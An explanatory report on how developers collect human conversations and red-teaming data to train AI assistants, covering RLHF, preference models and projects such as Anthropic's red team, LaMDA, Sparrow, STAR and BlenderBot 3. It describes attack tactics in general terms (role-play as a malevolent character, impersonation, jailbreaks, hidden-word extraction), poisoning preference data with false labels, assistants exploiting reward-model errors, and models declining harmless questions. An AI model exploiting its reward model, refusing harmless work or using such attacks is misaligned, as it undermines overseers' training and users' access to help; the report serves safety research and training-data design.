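# Collecting Human Conversations and Free-Form Red-Teaming Data to Train AI Assistants

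## What is collected and how it trains an assistant

An assistant model is a language model that a developer has trained to answer questions and help people in conversation. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Part of the training data comes from people's conversations with earlier versions. Some of these people wanted help with a letter or a piece of code, while others tried, at the developer's request, to make the model produce something harmful. The developer keeps both kinds of conversation, along with each person's judgement of the replies, and trains later versions on them.

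Most of what outsiders know about this work comes from papers published from 2020 to 2023. The best-documented project is one the AI company Anthropic ran in 2022. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the whole process, and *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the adversarial half.

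The first stage of training a language model produces a base model, which only continues text and is not yet an assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example using Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and scraps of web-page text. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

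That further training is called post-training. It usually starts with the model imitating good answers. Then a person compares two replies and picks one. People find it much easier to recognise the better of two answers than to write a good one themselves, and Lambert counts this among the main reasons the method works.

### Why developers want open-ended conversation

Developers can also do all this with a fixed list of questions, and some do. A list is easy to rerun, and every model gets the same questions, so the scores are comparable. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes one early list, RealToxicityPrompts, whose makers took 100,000 prompts from web text. But a list covers only what its makers thought to include, and its questions don't change in response to a model's answers.

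Bai and colleagues chose conversation because almost any task involving text can take place in a chat, and because chatting is familiar, so people can bring to it judgement that is easy to elicit but hard to write down as rules. For harmful behaviour, a further reason is that nobody has a complete list of the harms. When Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers sort 1,000 hostile conversations under 20 topic tags, "Other" was a common choice.

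Ganguli and colleagues' results also suggest that fixed lists of prompts can make a model look safer than it is. In earlier tests with fixed prompts, a model that began each chat with 14 sample dialogues of good conduct looked clearly less toxic than a plain one. When people could improvise attacks over several turns, the sample dialogues made no discernible difference to how often the attackers reported success. The researchers offered the weakness of fixed prompts only as a possible explanation and did not test it directly. *Reality Check* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate AI, likewise says that live adversarial conversation simulates real use in a way that static benchmarks cannot.

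Letting crowdworkers choose what to write allows variety but doesn't guarantee it. Some of the people Anthropic paid through online platforms to do short tasks settled on a template that asked for an insulting term, starting with a given letter, for some group. They could then change the group and the letter and send it again, and paying per task rewards this kind of repetition.

### From chat window to training signal

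Suppose someone asks an assistant model for help declining a wedding invitation. That message is one turn, and the message and the model's reply together make one exchange. The Anthropic interface showed two candidate replies, sometimes from the same model and sometimes from different ones. The person chose the more helpful and honest reply, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four such choices.

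Each choice becomes a comparison, which consists of the conversation so far, the reply that the person chose and the reply that the person rejected. People could also mark how strongly they preferred a reply, but Bai and colleagues discarded the choices at the weakest setting and gave all the others equal weight, so differences in strength among the remaining choices were lost. The chosen reply is only the better of the two, and both may be wrong.

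The comparisons then train a preference model, also called a reward model. This is a language model with a small extra layer that turns a conversation and a reply into a single number, the score. The scores have a meaning only relative to each other. If reply A scores sA and reply B scores sB, the predicted probability that a person will prefer A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

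The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which gives every item a positive strength and sets the chance that A beats B at A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score yields the expression above. If A scores 2.5 and B scores 1.5, the gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73% of people will prefer A. Scores of 10 and 9 give the same 73% because the gap is also 1. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

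Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices more probable. For each comparison, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. The push on the score gap equals one minus the probability of the person's choice, so less probable choices change the scores more. In this example, the push is 0.27 if the person chose A and 0.73 if the person chose B.

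Bai and colleagues checked these predictions against comparisons held out from training. A preference model trained only on requests for help was correct about as often as the formula predicted. A model also trained on hostile conversations was slightly under-confident.

Now the scores can stand in for the people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the assistant model writes a reply to a prompt, the preference model scores it, and an algorithm changes the assistant so that high-scoring replies become more likely. This repeats many thousands of times, and no person reads the replies. Bai and colleagues used 137,000 prompts from their collected conversations and another 369,000 that a language model had written in imitation of them. What a person types can therefore enter training twice, as the context of a comparison and as a prompt for practice. They also subtracted a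 small penalty for drifting from the starting model:

total reward = preference-model score − 0.001 × KL divergence

KL divergence measures how far the assistant's distribution of replies has moved from the original one. The researchers set the penalty on this divergence so low that they thought it might be unnecessary.

A known weakness of this arrangement is that the algorithm optimizes for high scores, and exploiting a mistake in the preference model can raise the score as much as a real improvement. To find out how soon this happens, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. They then trained assistants against one model and graded them with the other. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the scores from the model used for training were higher. Training may therefore amplify errors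 in the collected comparisons.

RLHF has since become one part of a longer process. Developers now also train models on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and they use AI models to make many of the comparisons. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs roughly a dollar or more, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent. Developers still use human comparisons. Lambert's rule of thumb is that these are noisy but low in bias, while AI judgements are consistent but prone to systematic bias.

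The large developers confirm in general terms that they still use data from people. Anthropic reports in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that workers on data platforms help improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". OpenAI lists information from users, human trainers and researchers among the training data for GPT-5.6, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* includes human-preference data. The developers publish little about how they collect this data. In its December 2025 *Google Transparency Report*, Stanford CRFM, which grades developers on openness, lists Google's methods of acquiring data as not disclosed because Google's wording left it unclear whether its list was complete. Lambert knows of no open model whose makers have released all their human preference data and the methods behind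 it.

### Helpfulness data and red-team data

The Anthropic project collected two kinds of comparisons, using slightly different versions of the interface. For the helpfulness data, people asked for advice, an answer or a finished task, and picked the more helpful reply. For the red-team data, people tried to draw out something harmful, such as a plan for a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply. In training on red-team data, the preference model therefore learns to score the chosen reply lower than the other. The project collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-team comparisons.

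Helpfulness data and red-teaming data cannot replace each other. Bai and colleagues found that preference models trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other. If a user asks for help robbing a bank, for example, a detailed plan is the more helpful reply and a refusal is the less harmful one, so a model that has learned only to reward help will wrongly rank the plan above the refusal. Preference models trained on a mixture of the two handled both.

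Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output, and a red-teamer is someone who does this on request. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, who interviewed 22 practitioners, trace the practice to military war games, in which one team had to think like the enemy, and from there to staged break-ins in computer security. These earlier exercises produced lists of weaknesses.

Much AI red-teaming still works that way. For the same system card, Anthropic had panels of specialists and non-specialists try to get help with biological and chemical weapons from its model and score how much they got. The results informed a judgement about risk. One successful attempt can be enough to decide such a test, and a long run of failed attempts is reassuring.

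Red-teaming for training data instead produces a large and varied set of labelled comparisons. Here an attack, meaning one red-teaming conversation, is useful even if it fails, because the red-teamer still judges a pair of replies at every turn. The same conversations can serve both purposes. Ganguli and colleagues define red-teaming as probing a model and then updating it, and Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found practitioners who reused existing collections for new tests. The following sections cover red-teaming for training data unless otherwise noted.

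### Variety and exposure

Both data streams in the Anthropic project were largely free-form, meaning the person chose the topic, wording and tactics. This freedom makes the data varied, but it also has two drawbacks.

Red-teamers read harmful text whenever they succeed, and an interface that shows two replies per turn doubles the amount they read. Anyone who later checks the transcripts reads the harmful text too, without having chosen the subject. Bai and colleagues warned their crowdworkers about upsetting content and often invited them to switch to ordinary requests for help. The developer cannot say in advance how bad the text will get because the exercise is deliberately open-ended.

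Free conversation can also harm the model, because the labels are harder to check. With a fixed list of questions, the developer can prepare correct answers and compare each label with them. In a free conversation, the same person invents the question and supplies the label, so there is no answer key. Trolls, who send hostile messages or false labels that the collector did not ask for, have the same freedom as everyone else. So do people who poison the data, which means planting data on purpose to change what a model learns. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) studies how an attacker can use poisoned preference data to steer a model's behaviour.

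Hostile text in red-team data doesn't show that its writer is a troll, because honest red-teamers write it too. In the earlier example, the request is for a bank robbery plan, and the two replies are a refusal and a usable plan. An honest red-teamer marks the plan as more harmful, so the preference model learns to score it lower. If a dishonest one marks the refusal as more harmful, the model learns to favour the plan. The request is the same in both cases. Only the false label does damage, because the preference model scores only the reply and treats the request as context.

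A false label can change the preference model much more than an honest one. If the model already scores the refusal 3 points higher, an honest label confirms its prediction and produces a gradient of only 0.05 on the gap between the scores. A false label produces a gradient of 0.95 in the opposite direction, about twenty times as large. Thousands of honest comparisons on the same subject will still outweigh a handful of false ones, but the few honest comparisons on a rarely raised subject may not.

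Screening red-team data for abusive language would remove much of what the red-teamers were hired to write, and it would miss false labels on politely worded requests.

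## Choosing who talks to the model

Filters struggle to separate useful hostile text from damaging labels after collection, so the choice of who talks to the model matters a lot. Developers have used crowdworkers paid per task, freelancers paid by the hour, their own employees, unpaid volunteers, subject experts, and organic users, who talk to a deployed model for their own purposes. These groups differ in what they think to ask, what they cost, and how hostile they are without being asked to be, although the amount of hostility depends heavily on the setting.

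### Crowdworkers and freelancers

Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 people in the United States for Anthropic's red team. They found 307 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for short online tasks, and 17 through Upwork, where clients hire freelancers. Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations, or less than two dollars per attack, and could finish at least two sets an hour. The freelancers earned $20 an hour. Hourly pay doesn't reward speed, so it gives workers less reason to use the time-saving insult template described earlier.

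The team produced 38,961 attacks, but about 50 people wrote roughly 80% of them, an average of more than 600 each. The size of the team is therefore a poor measure of how varied the data is, because one prolific person's favourite subject can appear hundreds of times. When Ganguli and colleagues controlled for the prolific workers, their main results about which models were hardest to attack still held. We can't tell from that check how many subjects or tactics the team would have found if the work had been spread more evenly.

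Only 115 of the 324 people answered a demographic survey. Of these, 82% were white and 64% had a college degree, about twice the share in the US population. One person identified as Hispanic, and nobody was under 25. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not connect these traits to the attacks. It also counted each respondent equally, however much they wrote, so it may not describe the 50 or so people who wrote most of the data.

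Crowdwork can be spread more evenly. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 crowdworkers born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* and asked each for six conversations, so no small group could dominate. They also recruited separately in 33 countries to stop the largest national workforces from filling the sample. Participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, including a survey, so each cost about £10.50. The sample still leaned white, Western and educated, and the conversations were almost entirely in English.

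### How the request changes the conversation

PRISM also shows how much a single sentence of instruction changes the same people's conversations. Kirk and colleagues asked each participant for two conversations about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community or country. Participants chatted with some of 21 language models and rated the replies.

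People tended to ask about popular culture, recipes and travel when they could choose any subject, and about abortion, gender identity and the Israel–Palestine conflict when asked for controversy. The researchers grouped the opening messages into 22 topics, and all but climate change were significantly linked to the kind of conversation requested. Personal characteristics were less consistently linked to topic. Older people asked more about elections and travel than younger people, for example, but only 11% of the links between personal characteristics and topics were significant after accounting for the type of conversation.

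The topics in turn affected which models people liked. The open model Zephyr-7B ranked highly in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, while Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. A developer who collects only everyday requests could train on preferences that don't hold for controversial topics.

Asking for controversy produced very little toxic text. OpenAI's moderation tool, a classifier that flags sexual, hateful, violent and similar content, flagged 0.06% of the PRISM data. The tool misses some harmful text, so the true figure may be higher. The model that a participant rated highest in the first turn stayed for the rest of the conversation. Kirk and colleagues also could not rule out that some people picked a worse model because it was more offensive and therefore more interesting to talk to.

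Google had used a similar three-way division for an earlier dialogue model, with outright attacks as one of the types. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, collected about 8,000 conversations for safety training, each five to ten exchanges long:

- In natural conversations, participants talked about anything they liked, as if with another person.
- In sensitive conversations, they chose a subject that they themselves considered controversial, polarizing or uncomfortable.
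- In adversarial conversations, they tried at every exchange to provoke an unsafe reply. If they got one within the first five exchanges, they stopped at five. If they had none after ten, they moved on.

Other people then checked each of the model's replies against a list of safety rules. They labelled 41,810 of 48,348 replies (86%) safe across the three types. A classifier trained on these labels should benefit from the natural conversations, which show how people talk when they are not attacking the model.

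### Employees

The LaMDA conversations came from employees, employee volunteers and crowdworkers. The demographic survey lists 106 volunteers and 20 crowdworkers, but some volunteers appear more than once because they attended several sessions. All the participants were in the United States. 56% were aged 25 to 34, and 44% had a graduate or professional degree, compared with about 10% in Anthropic's survey. Staff are easy for a developer to reach, but a group like this is likely to share many of the developers' blind spots. The annotators labelled only the model's messages, so the results don't show how often participants were hostile without being asked to be.

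Employees do have the advantage of knowing the system. When Anthropic's researchers informally attacked their own models, they found successful methods that were missing from the crowdworkers' data. One was to ask the model to play a malevolent character. The model, trained to be helpful, complied and produced offensive text in character.

### Volunteers

OpenAssistant, an open-source project described by Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues (2023) in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, was a large public experiment with volunteers. More than 13,500 people contributed through a website, and volunteers wrote most of the messages, including both the questions and the assistant's replies. The project stored the messages as trees, in which an opening question could have several competing replies and each reply could have several follow-ups. Other volunteers ranked the replies.

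Volunteers liked some jobs much more than others. Writing opening questions was so popular that the project had to hold a lottery to decide which ones to continue. It ended with 10,968 complete trees and another 52,159 that consisted of a single question with no reply. Good answers could require outside research, so the project gave extra points for them on a public leaderboard.

The collection covers 35 languages, and Spanish is unusually common because well-known figures in the Spanish machine-learning community promoted the project. The contributors were less diverse. In a survey of 270 people recruited through the project's chat server, 89% identified as male and the median age was 26. A small number of very active users again wrote a large share of the messages.

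Unpaid volunteers still need moderators. In a sample of 74,781 messages, the project had deleted 3,422, or 4.6%. That count can include messages that weren't trolling, because moderators could also delete a message for bad grammar or factual errors, and deleting one message removed all the replies below it. The deleted messages scored higher for toxicity than the rest, but their average scores were still low.

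### Organic users

Members of the public have their own reasons for talking to a model, so recruiters don't have to invent any. Two large collections show what they write. For *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) offered free conversations with 25 models on a public website and collected one million conversations from about 210,000 IP addresses in five months. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to share their transcripts, and collected 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses from April 2023 to May 2024.

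The two sites attracted different uses. Zheng and colleagues found that most questions in a sample of English conversations on their site were about coding and software. In a sample of English conversations on the WildChat site, 7% were about coding and 62% were requests for writing help. The choice of website therefore affects what a model learns to do, even among organic users.

To test how wide a range of messages each collection covered, Zhao and colleagues trained a copy of the same model on each collection's opening messages and measured how well it predicted the opening messages in the others. For two of the other collections, including OpenAssistant, the model trained on WildChat predicted the messages better than every model except the one trained on that collection. WildChat users' messages were also much longer, averaging 296 tokens (the word fragments that language models process),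 compared with 33 in OpenAssistant.

Some of this material is repetitive, as it is with paid workers. Many WildChat users pasted in jailbreaks (prompts meant to get a model past its safety training) from the internet. One appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users. Zheng and colleagues found groups of nearly identical messages that someone may have submitted by script.

Organic users don't have to be paid, but the developer has to pay to run the model for them. Zhao and colleagues suspended their GPT-4 service from July to October 2023 because of the expense. Ordinary use also produces few of the comparisons needed to train a preference model. LMSYS-Chat-1M, for example, has no human preference labels, so anyone who wants to train on preferences has to obtain the judgements separately.

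### Measuring hostility

Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool over several collections. The table adds the PRISM figure, which Kirk and colleagues got by running the same tool over their whole dataset.

| Collection | Who wrote the human side | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Experts | 0.00% of user messages |
| PRISM | Paid crowdworkers | 0.06% of the dataset |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | 0.53% of user messages |
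| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Organic users | 3.08% of user messages (1,000-example sample) |
| WildChat | Organic users | 6.05% of user messages |

The organic collections have clearly higher rates, but the exact figures depend on the method. A second classifier, Detoxify, flagged 8.12% of WildChat users' messages. Both classifiers flagged 3.73%, and at least one flagged 10.46%. Zhao and colleagues checked messages that only one classifier had flagged and found that most were toxic, so 10.46% is probably closer to the true rate. The figures also depend on whether researchers count messages or conversations. Zheng and colleagues report that 5% of LMSYS conversations contained unsafe content, but they counted a conversation if the tool flagged any message in it, including one from the model.

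A message can be toxic without being hostile to the model. Sexual content accounted for 89% of the toxic user messages in WildChat, and much of it presumably came from people who just wanted erotic fiction. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), which re-examines 777,453 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, uses a separate word list to find directed hostility. It also notes that people came to the LMSYS site to probe and compare models, and that such sessions include adversarial and explicit prompts early on. The LMSYS rates may therefore be higher than a developer would see in everyday use.

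Rates also varied widely within the same website. In the data from Zheng and colleagues, 3% of conversations with the model Vicuna-13B contained a flagged user message, compared with 23% for the larger Vicuna-33B. The same classifier labelled all of these messages, so, according to the 2026 analysis, the detector cannot account for differences between models.

### The BlenderBot 3 deployment

BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022, is the clearest example of a setting shaping its users. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 conversations from its first three and a half months. They classed 60,128 of these (26%) as adversarial because a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of the messages. They classed the other 167,509 as standard.

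The researchers themselves describe the 5% cut as "relatively arbitrary", and its effect depends on length. In a conversation of 19 messages, one flagged message is enough to cross the line. In a conversation of 23 messages, which is about the average, it takes two. One rude remark can therefore make a short chat adversarial and leave a long one standard. Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis with lower cuts, and also had crowdworkers judge a sample of the messages as good or bad:

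| A conversation is adversarial if flagged messages exceed | Adversarial conversations | People's messages judged good: standard | People's messages judged good: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60,128 (26%) | 75.4% | 45.5% |
| 2% | 94,513 (42%) | 79.6% | 52.5% |
| 1% | 106,908 (47%) | 80.7% | 55.2% |

The public was adversarial in between a quarter and nearly half of its conversations, depending on the cut, so the 26% is not a reliable measure of how users behave. The difference in quality is more robust, at 25 points or more with every cut. Part of it comes from the method, because messages that set off a safety classifier are also likely to strike a crowdworker as inappropriate. But people's messages in adversarial conversations were also more often bad for other reasons, such as ignoring what the bot had just written or making no sense. With the 5% cut, this was true of 31.5% of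 their messages in adversarial conversations and 19.8% in standard ones.

The bot did better than the people. Crowdworkers judged 85.5% of its messages good in standard conversations and 77.2% in adversarial ones. Its messages were inappropriate 0.6% of the time in standard conversations and 2.4% of the time in adversarial ones.

Users could also give the bot's messages a thumbs up or down, but they did so for fewer than one message in twenty. Crowdworkers agreed with 92% of the thumbs up in standard conversations and 81% in adversarial ones. The researchers concluded that much of the feedback from adversarial conversations was genuine, but they filtered out users whose feedback looked unreliable before training on the rest.

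The deployment also exposed a gap in data from paid workers. Meta had trained the bot's original safety classifier largely on crowdworkers' conversations. On labelled messages from the public, it scored 51 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines how many unsafe messages a classifier catches with how many of the messages it flags are unsafe. A new version trained on some of the public data scored 98. The comparison puts the old classifier at a disadvantage because it had already screened the bot's replies, so any unsafe reply in the data was one it had missed. Still, the old classifier had also divided the conversations into standard and adversarial, which is another reason to treat the 26% with caution.

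Publicity seems to have made the users more hostile. Before the launch, Meta had recruited a small group of people through advertisements, and their conversations were much less adversarial. After the press and social media picked up the story, many visitors wanted to discuss divisive politics, Facebook and Meta's chief executive. Design may matter as well. In LIGHT, an earlier role-playing game that Xu and colleagues point to, people earned points for playing their character well and mostly behaved. A developer that wants organic conversations can therefore try to limit trolling before collecting any data, by choosing how to announce the model and what to ask of its users.

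### When judging harm takes an expert

All these contributors can recognise an insult, but many cannot tell whether instructions for making a drug would work. Ganguli and colleagues ran into this problem when crowdworkers asked for ways to build a bomb or make methamphetamine, and they did not know whether those workers knew enough to assess the replies.

A lack of expertise matters only in some comparisons. If one reply is a refusal and the other is a recipe for a dangerous chemical, anyone can pick the more harmful one. If both are recipes but one wouldn't work, picking the more harmful one takes a chemist. Someone without the training may pick the longer or more confident reply, and the preference model then learns to penalize length and confidence instead of danger. Helpfulness data has a similar weakness. Kirk and colleagues warn that people may misjudge facts or let formatting sway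 them.

One way around this is to define harm by subject. LaMDA's safety rules prohibited advice about medical issues and investments, among other things. An annotator can see that a reply gives medical advice without knowing whether the advice is right. But sound and dangerous advice then get the same label, and a model trained on such labels may decline harmless questions.

Experts also think of different attacks. The models in the Anthropic project had learned some programming, yet none of the crowdworkers' attacks asked for malicious code. Ganguli and colleagues thought a group with more domain experts might have tried this. They also noted that the testers of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, who were chosen for their expertise, had examined copyright and trademarks, which the Anthropic project did not cover. They suggested bringing in specialist organizations and letting crowdworkers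 mark attacks that need an expert's judgement.

Anthropic's specialist panels in 2026 tested a finished model. Developers publish so little about their data collection that outsiders cannot tell how far paid experts have replaced general crowdworkers in writing and judging attacks for training. The case for experts is strongest where models can give detailed technical help, because their answers are then no longer limited to refusals and obviously useless ones. Chemists have no special authority on insults, prejudice or everyday requests, and a broad group of ordinary people is likely to find a wider range of problems in those areas.

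## Writing the red-team task and deciding how free it should be

A developer can specify the kind of harm, the topic, the tactics and the sort of user to pretend to be, or leave any of these choices to the red-teamers. Red-teamers who choose for themselves may find problems that nobody had listed, but they also tend to pick whatever comes to mind first. Assignments can fill gaps in the data, but only those that somebody already knows about.

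### Free tasks

Ganguli and colleagues asked Anthropic's red-teamers to "make the AI behave badly" and let them decide what counted as harmful. Each attack followed the same steps:

1. The red-teamer read the instructions, which included content warnings and a short list of example topics.
2. They wrote a short description of the attack they had in mind. The researchers hoped this would keep each attack to a single topic.
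3. They talked to the model for about four exchanges and chose between two replies each time. There was no strict limit, and most conversations had between one and four exchanges.
4. They rated their own success from 0 to 4.

People held conversations in sets of five, usually on five different topics, and could start another set after finishing one. The researchers asked them to be creative and discouraged obvious profanity, but otherwise gave little direction.

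The researchers also used the written descriptions to check whether some models looked weak only because their attackers had more harmful plans. They scored each description for harmfulness and controlled for it, and their main results held. They tried asking how harmful the replies were and how easily someone could act on them, but saw no clear pattern in the answers.

Red-teamers reported success in about 35% of attacks. Reviewers tagged a sample of the attacks, and the five most common subjects were discrimination, hate speech, incitement to violence, bullying, and non-violent misconduct such as lying and cheating. Attempts to elicit non-violent misconduct succeeded relatively often, perhaps because they were subtler. Across the whole dataset, requests for advice on violence also seemed to work better than attempts to elicit offensive language. Red-teamers therefore put a lot of effort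 into areas where the models were comparatively strong.

An earlier free task, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, used longer conversations. For *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers to chat naturally with one of Facebook's chatbots or a rival model while trying to provoke an unsafe reply. Each conversation had 14 turns, seven from each side. The crowdworker marked each bot reply as safe or unsafe and estimated what share of the population would object to the unsafe ones. Three other people then checked the labels.

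The task produced 5,784 conversations, and annotators marked about 40% of the messages offensive. A third of the offensive messages came from the bots, so roughly a quarter of the bots' messages and half of the people's were offensive. Being offensive was an effective tactic, since the bots replied offensively to about a third of people's offensive messages but to only 12.9% of their safe ones. People who are free to choose their tactics therefore have good reason to be offensive, and the data may contain too few polite attacks.

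Even so, the data was useful. Xu and colleagues used it to train a safety classifier for a chatbot, which changed the subject whenever the classifier flagged a message. On test conversations from the same task, people judged 94.4% of the chatbot's replies acceptable, compared with 87.2% when it used a classifier trained only on older data. Testing on the same task favours the new classifier. But with the new classifier, the chatbot also changed the subject less often in ordinary, friendly chat (0.3% of the time instead of 2.6%), so adversarial data can make a model safer without making it more evasive.

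### What free tasks miss

The gaps in the Anthropic data mentioned earlier suggest different changes to the task. The absence of requests for malicious code is a gap in subject matter. Ganguli and colleagues note that they could have mentioned code in the instructions, but they chose to be less prescriptive to encourage creativity, and they say it is unclear how to strike the right balance. The role-play attacks that only staff found are a gap in tactics, which a longer list of subjects wouldn't have filled. Reviewers often used the "Other" tag because red-teamers were finding harms that the researchers' 20 tags didn't describe, which is a reason to keep some freedom in the task. If the researchers had assigned attacks from those tags, they would probably have collected fewer examples of these harms. They suggest combining free attacks with ones assigned from a list of known harms.

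### Naming one rule to break

The red-team task for Sparrow, a research assistant model from DeepMind, named the harm to look for. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes 23 rules for the model, such as not to make threats, use stereotypes, offer financial advice or pretend to be human. The researchers kept each rule short and wrote it so that people could understand it without reading the others. A red-teamer saw one rule, tried to get the model to break it, and then recorded whether it had.

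In the final evaluation, which covered 18 of the rules, red-teamers got Sparrow to break the assigned rule in 8% of conversations. This rate cannot be compared with the 35% success rate that Anthropic's red-teamers reported, because the models were different and Anthropic's red-teamers could succeed by eliciting any harm. The 8% is also an average, and training did not reduce violations of the rules on stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, medical advice or legal advice. Glaese and colleagues had collected less data on these five rules out of concern for the people doing the work, and they list this as a possible cause. Protecting red-teamers from the most unpleasant subjects may therefore leave the model weaker on those subjects.

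The researchers also compared specific rules with a general instruction. They collected 538 conversations in which people tried to make the AI break a specific rule and 540 in which people tried to make it say anything harmful. The second group could see the specific rules as examples. Other people then gave each conversation two independent ratings for every rule, and nobody rated more than five rules for the same conversation.

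People given a specific rule were more likely to get the model to break it than people given the general instruction. The difference was especially large for financial advice, which people rarely thought to try even though it was on their list of examples. Adding code to Anthropic's list of example topics might not have produced many attacks involving code either. Assigning code to some of the red-teamers would have been more reliable.

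At least 19 conversations under the general instruction, or roughly one in thirty, revealed harms that none of the rules covered. All of them involved either misinformation or information that is risky to share. That is enough to justify keeping some free conversations, but it is a small number for a project that uses nothing else.

Specific rules also made the labels more useful. Annotators agreed more about whether a conversation had broken any of the specific rules (0.53) than about whether it was harmful in general (0.37), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers then trained two classifiers on the same conversations, one with labels tied to specific rules and the other with labels only for whether the conversation was safe. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that didn't, the first classifier ranked them correctly 85% of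 the time and the second 77%. With half the training data, the first was still correct 81% of the time. The test used only about 160 conversations, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that a developer with specific rules needs fewer harmful conversations, which means less exposure for the people who write them.

### Assigning several conditions at once

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, took direction further. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, uses a program to write a new assignment for each conversation. The program fills in a template with up to five conditions:

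- a rule for the model to break
- how aggressive to be (low, medium or high)
- a use for the model, such as searching for information or entertainment
- a topic, which the red-teamer chooses before starting
- for hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group to target, defined by gender, race or both

The red-teamers chose the topic and the wording themselves. In January 2024, 225 people produced 8,360 conversations this way, averaging about 16 turns each.

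Because the program assigns the conditions at random, researchers can compare how often the model fails under each one. In a free task, a group that few people thought to target would have too few conversations to compare. Weidinger and colleagues found no significant difference between races or between genders when they looked at each separately. When they looked at race and gender together, the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about some groups of women of colour than about white men.

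This kind of analysis needs a lot of data because each combination of categories needs enough conversations to give a reliable failure rate. Five racial and three gender categories, for example, make 15 combinations. Red-teamers can also keep only so many conditions in mind, so the researchers limited the conditions to five. They warn that a rigid assignment may prevent specialists from using their expertise, and suggest giving specialists the conditions as inspiration instead.

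The researchers also tested whether belonging to the targeted group affected how people attacked the model and judged its responses. Members of the targeted group judged that the model had broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for other annotators. The difference was not significant for stereotypes. Red-teamers who belonged to the targeted group were no more successful than others. This is a reason for a developer with few people from a particular group to ask them to review conversations instead of writing attacks.

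To see whether the assignments had narrowed the range of topics, Weidinger and colleagues compared samples from four sources: STAR, the Anthropic red team, a public red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacker conference, and conversations that users had flagged for unwanted behavior by a deployed model. Software grouped the conversations into 20 clusters by similarity, and people then named the clusters. The table shows some of the counts as shares of each sample.

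| Cluster | Anthropic (free) | DEF CON (free) | STAR (directed) | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Gender and racial bias, women | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Racism | 2% | 2% | 16% | 2% |
| Medicine and wellness | 4% | 4% | 14% | 4% |
| Personal and financial data, celebrities | 3% | 13% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1% | 0.4% | 1% | 30% |
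| Image analysis and software | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0% | 13% |

Open instructions did not produce a noticeably wider spread of topics than specific assignments. The three largest clusters held 52% of the Anthropic sample, where the red-teamers chose the subjects, and 56% of the STAR sample, where the conversations mostly dealt with what the assignments asked for.

None of the red-team samples looked much like the conversations users had flagged. Advice and software made up 44% of the flagged conversations but almost none of the red-team data. This is partly because users can flag an answer as useless as well as harmful, and because STAR's red-teamers could not upload files. The comparison used existing datasets from different models, so it can't isolate the effect of the instructions. It still suggests that developers should look at what real users complain about before deciding which harms to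 assign.

### Assigned goals with free tactics

In a student challenge at Sapienza University of Rome, the organisers fixed the goal and left the tactics open. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, gave 48 master's students two hours each to attack an Italian language model. They wanted the conversations for research on detecting attacks, but the task would also suit collecting data to train an assistant. The organisers divided the students into groups and assigned them tasks from a list of nine, which included eliciting gender bias, making the model invent facts and getting it to reveal a hidden word.

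The students produced 1,364 conversations, of which 185 (14%) succeeded. Although the goals were assigned, the students' tactics varied, and Giarrusso and colleagues identified 50 techniques. About half the conversations involved impersonation or a fictional scenario, the broad type of attack that Anthropic's staff had found but its crowdworkers had not. The task design may have had little to do with this, because the students were specializing in AI and robotics and prompts of this kind circulate widely online.

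Some goals were much easier than others. Attempts to get the model to ignore an arbitrary restriction succeeded 48% of the time. An overall success rate therefore depends heavily on which goals the organisers choose and how many people they assign to each.

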